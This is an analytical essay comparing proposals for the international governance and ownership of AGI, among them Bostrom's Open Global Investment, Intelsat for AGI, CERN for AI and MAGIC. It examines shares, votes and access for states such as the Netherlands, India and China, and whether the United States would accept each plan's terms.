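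International agreements are optional. Governments could add arms control, non-aggression pacts or a treaty protecting the company's independence, even after the company was running.

A state without shares would get no dividend, no vote and no guaranteed access to the models. It could still regulate AI products within its borders, tax its residents' dividends and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, although Bostrom says governments could too.

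He considers whether countries without shares would need any. If AGI led to the settlement of space, one person who owned 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by giving away a single galaxy. But he doesn't rely on this. The wealth might never appear, generous people might change, and a government worried about its position today would take little comfort from it.

### Protection against expropriation

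Foreigners will not buy shares that they expect the host government to seize. The government could be strongly tempted to seize them, because an AGI company might earn extraordinary profits, matter greatly to national security and be blamed for destroying jobs. Arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by placing factories in politically important districts, but an AGI company would employ few people for its size, so this would protect it less.

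Bostrom suggests several safeguards. Political leaders could promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could put some of its data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, so that no government could seize everything. It would also have defenders at home if influential Americans owned shares.

The most unusual safeguard is a remote switch that foreign governments would control together. For example, nine countries might hold keys, and American data centres would run only while at least four of them sent signed messages. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages. This is the closest the model comes to giving states votes, but it would work only if the host could not remove the switch.

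Bostrom also thinks property law is more reliable than a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended that cooperation. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a law. But the Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, such as the freezing of foreign assets during security crises.

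This protects shareholders' money better than any influence their shares give them. A court could order the US government to pay for shares it had confiscated, but the owner would still have lost their vote on how to deploy AGI. If the government banned the company from selling its best models abroad, foreign shareholders would keep their shares and would probably have no claim to compensation.

### Why Bostrom prefers it to the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models

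Bostrom first compares Open Global Investment with a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which the American government would run alone. That project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and about 0.96 for a national project, even on the generous assumption that every American has an equal stake in it.

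On these figures, shares do better than an American project, but not better than an international one. If the 760 million people in the nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI had equal stakes, the same method would give about 0.91, the same as for the stock market. The comparison also assumes that influence follows ownership, which would not be true if founders held special voting shares.

Bostrom concedes that a CERN for AGI could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers. But he argues that it would need huge public funding, take a long time to set up and probably develop AI more slowly than a company. It would also be hard to stop its staff from stealing models, because they would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Companies and governments could still run rival projects unless they agreed to a ban. Bostrom suggests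 that if they were willing to do that, they might also be willing to stand aside for a company in which they could invest. He admits that they might find it easier to give way to a joint body than to an American firm.

Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 support his argument about funding. They raised nearly $120 billion in total, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That is about three times the budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposed for the first three years of CERN for AI.

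Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's model because its members invested money and expected a return. Bostrom thinks private investors would improve on Intelsat's design, because they would cover much of the cost for governments and because rich and powerful people with their own money in the project would resist a seizure. MacAskill's later plan also allows private investors, so his model and Bostrom's now differ less than when Bostrom compared them.

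Bostrom sees two reasons why other countries might still prefer a project modelled on Intelsat. A partnership of governments might seem a more legitimate developer of AGI than a foreign company, and it might not have to pay American tax. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, the US government would collect $21 billion on $100 billion of taxable profit before any shareholder received a dividend, even if no American owned a share. That 21 per cent is larger than the biggest stake he suggests allowing any one foreign country to buy.

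Bostrom argues that his model could be set up quickly because the companies, stock exchanges and property laws already exist, whereas governments could take years to negotiate a treaty. If AGI is close, an imperfect arrangement that is ready may be worth more than a better one that arrives too late. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, on LessWrong, includes a table that puts the set-up time at months for Bostrom's model and years for the others, though many of its entries are the compilers' own judgments.

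This argument is much stronger for several competing companies than for AGI Corp. To create a single leader, Congress or regulators would have to suspend antitrust law, license one company and suppress the others, all against powerful opposition. But a single leader could most easily slow down for safety. Short timelines therefore favour the version with several companies, which does least to reduce the pressure to race.

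### Objections from readers

Readers on LessWrong objected that ownership would depend on wealth. One called the ability to buy shares an arbitrary way to choose who should have so much power, because it does not select for wisdom or concern for others. Bostrom accepts in the paper that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He replies that they would probably have even less under an American national project, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Those buyers would still need enough money, and 1 per cent of Anthropic cost $13 billion after its first day of trading, when the company was worth about $1.3 trillion. Intelsat for AGI at least reserves some equity for countries that cannot pay.

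Another difficulty is that shareholders do not control a company if its home government tells it what to do. Bostrom says this already happens in the American arms industry, where the government is the main customer, places its own staff in factories and can make companies put its orders first. A federal committee can also block foreign investments, cap them or restrict the votes and information that come with them.

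In reply to a reader, Bostrom argued that his model gives two parties the power to stop a dangerous system, while a national project gives it to only one. The company can refuse to build or release the system, and the host government can forbid it. This is an advantage for safety, but the company and the government could easily both be American. Foreign shareholders would influence the company's decision only if they had enough votes to sway its board, and they would have no say in the government's. Gulf funds already owned shares in Anthropic when the US government shut down the company's Fable 5 model, and their ownership did not keep the model available.

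A sceptical reader thought foreign governments would not trust any American guarantee while Donald Trump was president. Bostrom answered that foreigners still wanted American assets and that the yield on 30-year government bonds was not very high by historical standards. He added that if people had lost faith in America's other promises but not in its financial ones, that would be a reason to build on property rights. The reader replied that he owned American assets himself, but only because he could not afford to miss the gains. Bond yields are reasonable evidence that investors expect repayment, but much weaker evidence about whether Washington would let a foreign government use its votes in an AI company.

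If the leading company were Chinese, investors would have weaker legal protection and the Communist Party might interfere more. Bostrom says these problems make a Chinese version less likely rather than less desirable, because the model by definition exists only where foreign investors have reasonable assurances. The definition is fair, but it means the model is not an option for every country that might develop AGI first.

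Wei Dai, who says he turned down an early invitation to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom was reluctant to punish people afterwards for following the existing rules, but was open to higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put each Anthropic co-founder's paper fortune at more than $20 billion, so a tax starting at $1 trillion would not affect any of them.

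Bostrom means the model to last only until people can design something better, perhaps with advice from superintelligent AI, but one reader feared that by then the company would be too powerful to reform. The better the safeguards against expropriation worked, the harder it would be for a later government to change who owned AGI. Shares also have no expiry date, whereas the Intelsat for AGI treaty sets a deadline for replacing its terms.

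### The state funds that already own shares

Governments have begun to invest much as Bostrom hoped. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists these holdings:

- MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
- The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI.
- HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in xAI.

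Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is also a shareholder in Anthropic and plans to remain one, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

MGX is the clearest case of a state buying into several possible winners at once. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds but later reversed that decision. MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and joined its $65 billion round in May.

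Semafor does not give the size of these stakes or the votes attached to them, but they are probably far below Bostrom's 20 per cent limit. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* that MGX raised $49 billion for its first fund, some of it from investors in North America, Asia and Europe. If MGX had spent the whole fund on Anthropic at the May valuation of $965 billion, it would have bought about 5 per cent. At the value after the first day of trading, 20 per cent would have cost $260 billion, so very few governments would ever reach the limit.

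### What Anthropic's listing changed

Two of the three companies now have publicly traded shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares, roughly 8.5 per cent of the company, at $83 each. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

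Anyone with access to the American stock market can now buy shares in Anthropic. A reader of Bostrom's paper had called this a key step towards his model. But he also wanted the first sale to spread ownership widely, and Anthropic's fell short of that. The company's bankers told investors that existing backers would have priority. The Irish Times reported that about half of the institutions that asked for shares got none and that individual investors received 15 per cent of the offering.

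The listing did far less to spread control. Anthropic has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Directors it can elect, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% between them | None without Class F |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% | Three |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four, one of them with a further approval |
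| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None, except on a few issues | None |

The Class F share earns no profits. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) estimates that the founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic through their other shares. Those are Class A shares, which raise the founders' combined vote above 50.1 per cent. The trust has up to five members, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks, because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

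The Gulf funds and GIC probably hold Class A shares, since Class N went mainly to Anthropic's business partners. A fund with 20 per cent of the Class A shares would have about 10 per cent of the general vote and could not win or block a vote without the founders. Even if foreign governments bought every Class A share, they would have 49.9 per cent of the general vote and could not elect a director. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company after the sale, but none of those shares has a general vote.

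Amazon or Google could sell its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, such as a foreign fund, and the shares would then generally become Class A and gain votes. The founders would not lose voting power, because all Class A shares together would still have 49.9 per cent of the votes. Only the other Class A shareholders would lose voting power.

The founders' control could eventually end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a rule that applies if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic would cancel the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders, including any foreign governments among them, could then choose the three directors the founders choose now. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

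## What three countries would receive under each proposal

The Netherlands, India and China would each get something quite different from a joint project. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. India has more people than any other country, but no proposal names it as a founder. China is the main rival of the United States. In the table, "not stated" marks any point a proposal leaves open. The MAGIC rows assume each country signs, and the Intelsat for AGI row for India assumes India stays outside the project in good standing.

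| Proposal | State | Shares | Votes | Access | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Netherlands | Not stated, beyond a possible share of any surplus | Yes, partly by investment | Models in both security tiers | Pay; protect sensitive technology |
| CERN for AI | India | Not stated | None as a partial member | Open models; lower-security work if it joins | Pay, if it joins |
| CERN for AI | China | Not stated | Not stated | Open models, while the releases last | Not stated |
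| Bridge-power partnership | Netherlands | Not stated | Not stated | Guaranteed and cheap | Contribute money, computers, data or staff |
| Bridge-power partnership | India | Not stated | Not stated | Guaranteed and cheap, if it joins | Contribute, if it joins |
| Bridge-power partnership | China | None | None | Not stated | None |
| MAGIC | Netherlands | Not stated | Not stated | "Equitable" benefits | Train below 10^24 FLOP; enforce export controls |
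| MAGIC | India | Not stated | Not stated | "Equitable" benefits | Train below 10^24 FLOP; enforce export controls |
| MAGIC | China | Not stated | Not stated | "Equitable" benefits | Train below 10^24 FLOP; enforce export controls |
| Intelsat for AGI | Netherlands | About 1%, if founders divide by GDP | By equity, and as one of nine founders | Paid use of some models; may buy frontier chips | Invest; ask permission above 10^27 FLOP |
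| Intelsat for AGI | India | About 0.9%, free | Probably none | Paid use of some models | Ask permission above 10^27 FLOP; no aggression against members |
| Intelsat for AGI | China | From nothing to 23% | Only if it buys shares | Depends on whether it joins | Depends on whether it joins |
| Open Global Investment | Netherlands | What it buys, perhaps up to 20% | Those attached to its shares | Not guaranteed | None |
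| Open Global Investment | India | What it buys, perhaps up to 20% | Those attached to its shares | Not guaranteed | None |
| Open Global Investment | China | What it buys, perhaps up to 20% | Those attached to its shares, perhaps only the weakest class | Not guaranteed | None |

Only Intelsat for AGI gives enough figures to estimate what a particular state would own.

### The Netherlands and the 1 per cent threshold

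A country must supply more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a seat on the board of governors of Intelsat for AGI. This calculation assumes that the eight founders other than the United States divide their 15 percentage points of equity in proportion to GDP. The GDP figures below for Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are IMF projections for 2026, as reproduced in Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*. The figures for the other five founders are round approximations.

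| Founder | GDP ($ trillion) | Equity (points) | Share of investment at the start (%) | Share once all 90 paid-for points are sold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Australia | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Netherlands | 1.4 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
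| New Zealand | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Netherlands would own slightly less than 1 per cent of the project but still get a seat, because the ten reserved points, which nobody pays for, don't count as investment. New Zealand would fall far short of qualifying for one. If the eight split their points equally instead, each would have a seat.

The Netherlands could lose its seat. The last column assumes that everyone pays the same price per point, but later buyers will probably pay more if the first training runs succeed. If they paid over 25 per cent more than the founders, the Dutch share of the money invested would drop below 1 per cent. The Netherlands apparently couldn't buy extra shares to prevent this, since the 23 points still for sale are for non-founding members. The draft does not say whether a country that falls below the threshold loses its seat, or how a founder without a seat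 would vote.

Dividing by GDP also gives the Netherlands no credit for ASML, which is the reason it is a founder. The draft treaty lets members contribute goods and services instead of money, so the Dutch government could ask to supply chip-making machines, but it would first have to buy them from ASML, a private company. The Dutch might do better to negotiate a fixed share before signing, as the United States does in this plan. If all nine founders divided their 67 points by GDP, the United States would get about 40 rather than 52.

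The Netherlands would have three to five times as much voting weight in CERN for AI as in Intelsat for AGI. CERN for AI's 33 possible members have a combined GDP of roughly $31 trillion, so the Dutch would supply about 4.5 per cent of the money if contributions followed GDP. Their share of the vote would range from 3.0 per cent, if all votes were equal, to 4.5 per cent, if votes depended entirely on investment. They would pay about €1.4–1.6 billion over three years if the members paid for everything. Intelsat for AGI is far more likely to build AGI, but the Dutch part of one leading training run would cost between $1.2 billion and $11 billion, using the low and high prices per point worked out earlier.

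The Netherlands would have to give up more under MAGIC than most signatories. Every member would have to enforce the export controls that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, but few make anything the controls cover. The Dutch would lose sales of chip-making equipment, and the plan does not mention compensation. The bridge-power partnership has a similar omission, since its list of possible contributions includes computers, data and talent but not the machines that make chips.

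### India's part of the reserved 10 per cent

India would not have to pay for its shares in Intelsat for AGI. Half of the reserve would be split equally among countries, giving India 0.026 points if all 193 members of the United Nations were in good standing. The other half would be divided by population. India has about 1.47 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, so it would get another 0.89 points, for a total of 0.91.

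This assumes that the founders also share in the reserve. The draft treaty suggests that they do, because it gives members their benefits "in addition to" those of non-members in good standing. If the founders took nothing from the reserve, India's share would rise to 1.0. If China also received nothing, India's share would be 1.2. Other non-members would therefore gain whenever the project punished one of them by withholding its share, unless the project kept the forfeited shares.

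India would own nearly as much as the Netherlands, but it has about 80 times as many people. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, India would receive $9.1 billion, or about $6 a person. The Netherlands would receive about $530 a person. Nauru, with some 12,000 people, would receive more than $20,000 a person despite investing nothing, because half the reserve is divided without regard to population.

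Six dollars is not much in return for giving up the right to train frontier models, although India might not be able to train one soon. The free shares are still worth having. India would have needed about $12 billion to buy 0.91 per cent of Anthropic under Bostrom's model, at the share price after the company's first day of trading.

India might do better if it also bought a small stake in Intelsat for AGI. At the founders' prices, just over 0.9 points would cost between $1.2 billion and $10 billion, and would secure a board seat once all the shares were sold. India would then have votes and the right to buy frontier chips, and on the draft's wording it would keep its free shares. For a government that wants to run large models on its own computers, the right to buy chips could easily be worth more than the dividend.

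India could receive far more under MAGIC, or less, depending on how the benefits are divided. An equal division among 193 countries would give India 0.5 per cent, while a division by population would give it nearly 18 per cent. Hausenloy and colleagues expect developing countries to suffer some of the greatest harm from dangerous AI and say these countries find it hard to restrain global technology companies by themselves. This is a good reason to include India, but it doesn't determine which share India would receive.

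The bridge-power partnership would probably admit India. India seems to fit Abecassis and colleagues' description of a bridge power, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, co-wrote the proposal. But Abecassis and colleagues don't list the members, and they suggest several levels of participation, from founding member to research partner. A research partner might not get the cheap access that makes the plan attractive.

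### China's three options in Intelsat for AGI

China could buy shares and join, stay outside in good standing, or keep its own frontier programme and lose its AI-related trade. In the table below, the figures for joining assume that China buys every share on offer and that the reserved shares carry no votes.

| | Buy shares and join | Stay outside in good standing | Lose good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
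| Equity | Up to 23 points, perhaps plus 0.88 | About 0.88 points | None |
| Dividend from $1 trillion of profit | Up to $230 billion, perhaps plus $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion | None |
| Votes | Up to 25.6% | Probably none | None |
| Frontier chips | May buy | No right to buy | No right to buy |
| Training above 10^27 FLOP | With permission | With permission | No limit that China has accepted |
| AI-related trade | Yes | Yes | No |

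Buying all 23 points at the founders' prices would cost China between $30 billion and $255 billion. China still could not block a major decision alone, because that requires more than a third of the votes. But its purchase could weaken America's allies, because under the draft treaty's voting rule the United States and China would together hold 83 per cent of the votes and could pass any major decision against all eight other founders. The rule in the main proposal would prevent this because it also requires the consent of six founders. The smaller founders therefore have a strong reason to insist on that rule before they invite China to join.

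China may consider 23 points too few, since it would have about 34 if it received as many points per dollar of GDP as the United States. Chinese negotiators would presumably prefer to use GDP figures adjusted for prices. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) puts the Chinese economy $11.2 trillion behind the American one at market exchange rates but 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead after that adjustment.

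China would give up a lot by staying outside in good standing because, unlike India, it already has the computers for a run above the limit. Abecassis and colleagues put China's computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 231,000 H100 chips. At the chip speed used earlier, these could perform 10^27 operations in about four months if they did nothing else. The six G7 countries other than the United States would have needed a year. Under MAGIC, China would give up much more, since the same chips would reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three hours.

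China might also struggle to qualify, because the draft gives no date from which its rule against cyberattacks and other aggression applies. Western governments have blamed Chinese state hackers for many attacks, so they could say that China had broken the rule before the project began. If Taiwan joined as Chinese Taipei, China's military pressure on the island might also count as aggression against a member. China would have no vote on whether the cyberattacks or the pressure on Taiwan broke the rule.

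If China kept racing, the trade ban would hurt it most where it depends on foreign chips and equipment. Forethought hopes that supplier countries outside the project would also agree not to sell to countries that lack good standing. A complete ban would also hurt China's customers. Abecassis and colleagues note that American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open models, and Indian companies could have the same reason to use them. The draft does not specify whether India would lose its own standing if it kept trading with China.

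The other proposals give China less to decide. China could help lead MAGIC, but that proposal doesn't specify how much its vote would count. CERN for AI would protect sensitive technology from "geopolitical competitors", which would presumably include China. The bridge-power partnership would exclude China.

Under Open Global Investment, China could buy shares without giving up anything, though Bostrom says that investors from countries on poor terms with the United States might need special waivers. He accepts that shares would not currently be enough to make a rival abandon its own programme, because the United States could refuse to sell it the best systems. He thinks they might still lead the rival to race less hard. This is plausible, but a government that fears for its security would probably keep racing while collecting dividends.

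### Profits or low prices

A country outside the founding group may gain more from cheap access than from shares. India accounts for about 3.6 per cent of the world economy. If Intelsat for AGI made its $1 trillion profit by charging customers more than its costs, and each country bought its services in proportion to GDP, Indian customers would supply $36 billion of that profit and India would get $9 billion back. The United States would supply about $260 billion and receive $520 billion, while the Netherlands would roughly break even.

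India should therefore want the project to charge less, even though its dividend would shrink. It would benefit more from a higher dividend than from lower prices only if it bought less than about 0.9 per cent of the project's services. As a shareholder, the United States would want higher prices, and it could presumably set them with its own votes. Forethought's main proposal promises countries in good standing "cheap" access, but the draft treaty lets them purchase access and doesn't specify a low price. For India, restoring the word "cheap", with a formula to define it, might be worth more than doubling the reserve.

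CERN for AI would give everyone its early models for free, and the bridge-power partnership promises its members low prices. Under Open Global Investment, the number of AGI companies matters more to India than its right to buy shares. Bostrom notes that competition between several AGI companies could eliminate much of the profit. Customers would keep the money that shareholders lost, including customers in countries too poor to invest. If there were only one AGI Corp, competition would not protect customers from high prices.

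### Founders, latecomers and outsiders

If India bought five percentage points of Intelsat for AGI, it would have about five times as many votes as the Netherlands but not the same political rights. Under the main proposal, major decisions need the consent of six founders, and of these two countries only the Netherlands would count towards the six. CERN for AI would also let founders block certain changes that the full membership supports. Under both plans, a country that expects to grow richer has a strong reason to join at the start, even with a small stake. MAGIC does not specify what status later members would have. Bostrom's model treats states alike if they own the same shares, although the votes that carry the most weight may go to a company's founders or to citizens of approved countries.

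The proposals also differ in what they offer countries that never join, and much of the difference comes from how far each one would restrict those countries. CERN for AI, the bridge-power partnership and Open Global Investment would let outsiders train whatever they liked, so there is no restraint to reward. Intelsat for AGI would ask outsiders to limit their training and reward them for doing so. MAGIC has a much lower ceiling on training and so needs even more restraint, but it reserves its benefits for signatories and relies on chip controls to restrain everyone else. Those controls might work against a country with no chip industry, but would be much less likely to work against China, which could refuse to sign and already has enough chips to exceed the ceiling several times a day.

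## Would the leading state accept these terms?

The five main proposals differ greatly in what they would require of the United States, which leads in AI. MAGIC would require it to end frontier development at its own companies, and Intelsat for AGI would require it to share profits and some major decisions with other governments. Open Global Investment would mainly require it not to seize foreigners' shares. Neither the Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI nor the bridge-power partnership needs American consent, though both would rely on American chips.

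The argument over feasibility is therefore mainly about Intelsat for AGI. Forethought calls the plan unusually feasible for an international project because other countries would influence only a few decisions.

### What partners could offer

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill bases his case on American self-interest. The United States would largely control a monopoly on AGI, and its partners would help provide the money, staff and chips.

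Foreign researchers might become nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. Some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to work for a purely national government project. MacAskill thinks an international project would attract more of them and make them more willing to accept strict security, especially if the president at the time was unpopular among researchers.

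An agreement could give the project priority whenever chips were short, or even guarantee that nobody else could buy the most advanced ones. ASML and TSMC might expand faster if governments promised them orders. Member governments could also require chip companies to strengthen their cybersecurity.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar case for a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He adds that Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap energy for data centres. Borrowing might also cost less, because several governments would share the debt and lenders would face less risk from any one of them.

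Belfield also thinks a joint project would frighten America's rivals less. A president who wanted to use advanced AI in a surprise attack would have to persuade several allied governments in secret, which would be hard. The partners would need to tell one another about planned training runs and test results, and they could share some of that information with China without revealing anything useful to a spy.

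The United States may not need to share votes to get most of these benefits. It already buys Dutch machines and hires British and Canadian researchers. It would have a reason to share votes in return for these benefits only if it might otherwise lose them, so the case for joining depends heavily on what allies could credibly threaten to withhold.

### What allies could threaten

MacAskill lists many threats that other countries could make. Those in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell to the United States, or offer to supply China instead. Other governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products or buy up chips that they would use only in a joint project. They could also build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China. At the extreme, some countries might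 threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

He accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today. But governments could behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it.

The threat to withhold equipment is the most specific, but its timing is a problem. An embargo would stop the United States from adding chips, but the country would still have those already in American data centres, which hold roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. MacAskill and Hadshar note in their Intelsat study for Forethought that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the country owns enough chips to develop AGI. Allies would be most willing to impose an embargo when AGI seemed close, but by then it might be too late. They would have more leverage several years earlier, when few of them would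 see a reason to risk a break with Washington.

MacAskill's choice of founders weakens the threat further because it leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could withhold new chip-making machines, but this would limit how fast TSMC could expand without immediately stopping its existing factories.

Another weakness Belfield sees is that America's East Asian allies rely on it for defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or hope that Britain or France would do it, and he finds both doubtful. He thinks an allied project without the United States could be competitive on paper, since it could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with European energy and British and Canadian researchers. But he calls it "very much a second-best alternative" for the allies, which limits how much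 they could gain by threatening to build it.

A simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It modeled the US-China conflict over semiconductors with 13 simulated actors, including governments, chip companies and AI laboratories. When the actors could choose their own partners, they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both American and Chinese members. The suppliers and countries that could have joined either side, including TSMC and the toolmakers of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, joined the Western one. When the rules required every actor to propose a deal with a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included members from both sides, but their deals left out the most advanced chips. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the simulated actors relied on the past record of the countries and companies they represented, and AGI would be a new situation. Still,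 that record gives little support to the idea that the Netherlands would supply China to win a vote on an AGI board.

MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible because the plan asks so little of the United States, which would still control the great majority of what happened. He says the same was true when Intelsat began.

This reply works better for versions of the plan that constrain the United States less. Needing five other founders' consent for major decisions would be a large concession, and the United States would probably make it only under real pressure. It could easily accept the draft treaty, which omits that rule, but its allies would then have hardly any protection.

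### Whether the United States needs the money

MacAskill lists cost-sharing first among the benefits, but private investors already supply large sums. Anthropic alone raised about $215 billion in 2026, through funding rounds in February and May and its share sales in November. The table compares the proposals' statements about cost with that total.

| Proposal | Stated budget or cost | Compared with Anthropic's $215 billion |
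|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Less than a fifth |
| Bridge-power partnership | No total; $6.6 billion for a leading training run and $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 | About an eighth for one of each |
| Airbus for AI | About $150,000 of computing time for a first version | Negligible |
| MAGIC | Not stated | – |
| Intelsat for AGI | No total; MacAskill mentions investments of $1 trillion and $10 trillion | About 5 to 47 times as much |
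| Open Global Investment | None; investors decide | Anthropic is an example of the model |

Anthropic will not spend all this money in a year, so the comparison shows how much investors are willing to provide, not how much a frontier project costs. The comparison also covers only one of several American companies. Even so, it is hard to argue that the United States currently needs money from allied taxpayers. Belfield, who finished his paper in September 2024, wrote that a company investing hundreds of billions of dollars in a cluster and training run would be "betting the company". Anthropic has since raised a sum of that order by selling shares.

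Cost-sharing would matter more if MacAskill's forecast of a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade is right. He thinks it might be politically difficult to put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion, so he would like governments to start early. Governments could help in ways that investors can't, such as ordering power stations, waiving environmental rules or promising years in advance to buy very large numbers of chips. But if the cost is closer to the roughly $38 billion that the bridge-power blueprint's method gives, private companies could pay without help.

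The terms are not especially generous to the United States either. Suppose one stage of Intelsat for AGI costs $100 billion and other investors buy all the shares on offer. The United States would pay $57.8 billion, because it holds 52 of the 90 percentage points that investors pay for, but it would receive only 52 per cent of the profits. The other 5.8 percentage points are its contribution to the reserve for countries in good standing. If it instead raised the remaining $42.2 billion from private investors on equal terms, it would keep 57.8 per cent of the profits and wouldn't have to give any foreign government a vote. The difference might be worth paying to persuade most of the world not to train dangerous models, but partners would save the United States no more money than ordinary investors would.

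A state with plentiful private capital may still choose to share a project. In the 1960s Comsat raised $200 million from investors, the whole expected cost of the satellite system, and they wanted more shares than it had to sell. The American government still chose to share Intelsat, mainly for its Cold War aims in developing countries. A government could share AGI too, but it would need a comparable political reason, because money alone would not be enough.

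### How AGI differs from satellites

MacAskill and Hadshar identify four differences between AGI and satellites. They think Intelsat is still a useful model and that some of the differences make an agreement easier.

**The benefits are larger.** They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, even before AGI. Even a small share would be worth so much that allies might accept terms that favour the United States. This is a good argument about the allies, but the leading state has more reason to refuse, since each percentage point it gives away is also worth more.

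**Military uses matter more for AGI than they did for Intelsat.** Armed forces wanted satellites for communication, but they could build separate systems for secret messages and leave Intelsat to handle commercial traffic. AGI could help with intelligence, strategy, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, and the same model might do all of these and office work too. The United States would therefore be less willing to share it, and American export law might make sharing difficult even if the president agreed. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few trusted founders. They also hope that AI could monitor how members use a model, or that AGI will help defenders more than attackers, but they don't claim to know that either is true.

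**Governments own less of the technology.** In the 1960s the American government had paid for much of the satellite research and controlled every rocket that could launch a satellite. Private companies now own almost all AI chips and lead the research. The government would have to bring in these companies before it could share anything with allies. Belfield thinks that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would provoke lawsuits and damage a stock market that depends heavily on technology shares. He expects any project to let the companies keep making profits. That would leave less to divide among member states.

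**The United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for Intelsat.** It could have built Intelsat alone, but it can't yet make the best AI chips without TSMC and ASML. This gives allies a better bargaining position than the Europeans had in 1964. But MacAskill and Hadshar warn that governments with leverage might hold out for better terms and slow the talks.

The military difference seems the most serious. Large benefits and dependence on allies affect how much others must offer the leading state to reach an agreement, and companies can be paid to take part. But a government that sees a technology as vital to its security may refuse to share control of it, whatever others offer.

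### How the authors rate their own plans

MacAskill tentatively thinks that an international project is the most desirable of the feasible ways to govern the arrival of superintelligence. He worries about the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be, and also that a committee of governments might make worse decisions.

He has also become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips, would be fairly muted. If progress is slower, the first project to build AGI is less likely to gain an overwhelming lead, and a monopoly that can pause becomes less necessary. He also thinks companies are more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because customers will pay for systems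 that work properly. If that incentive is strong enough to make AI safe, the project has less to add.

Both changes weaken the case for a joint project, but a muted software explosion could also strengthen the allies' threats. Progress would then depend more on new chips, so the countries that supply them would keep their leverage for longer. That might make a joint project easier to negotiate.

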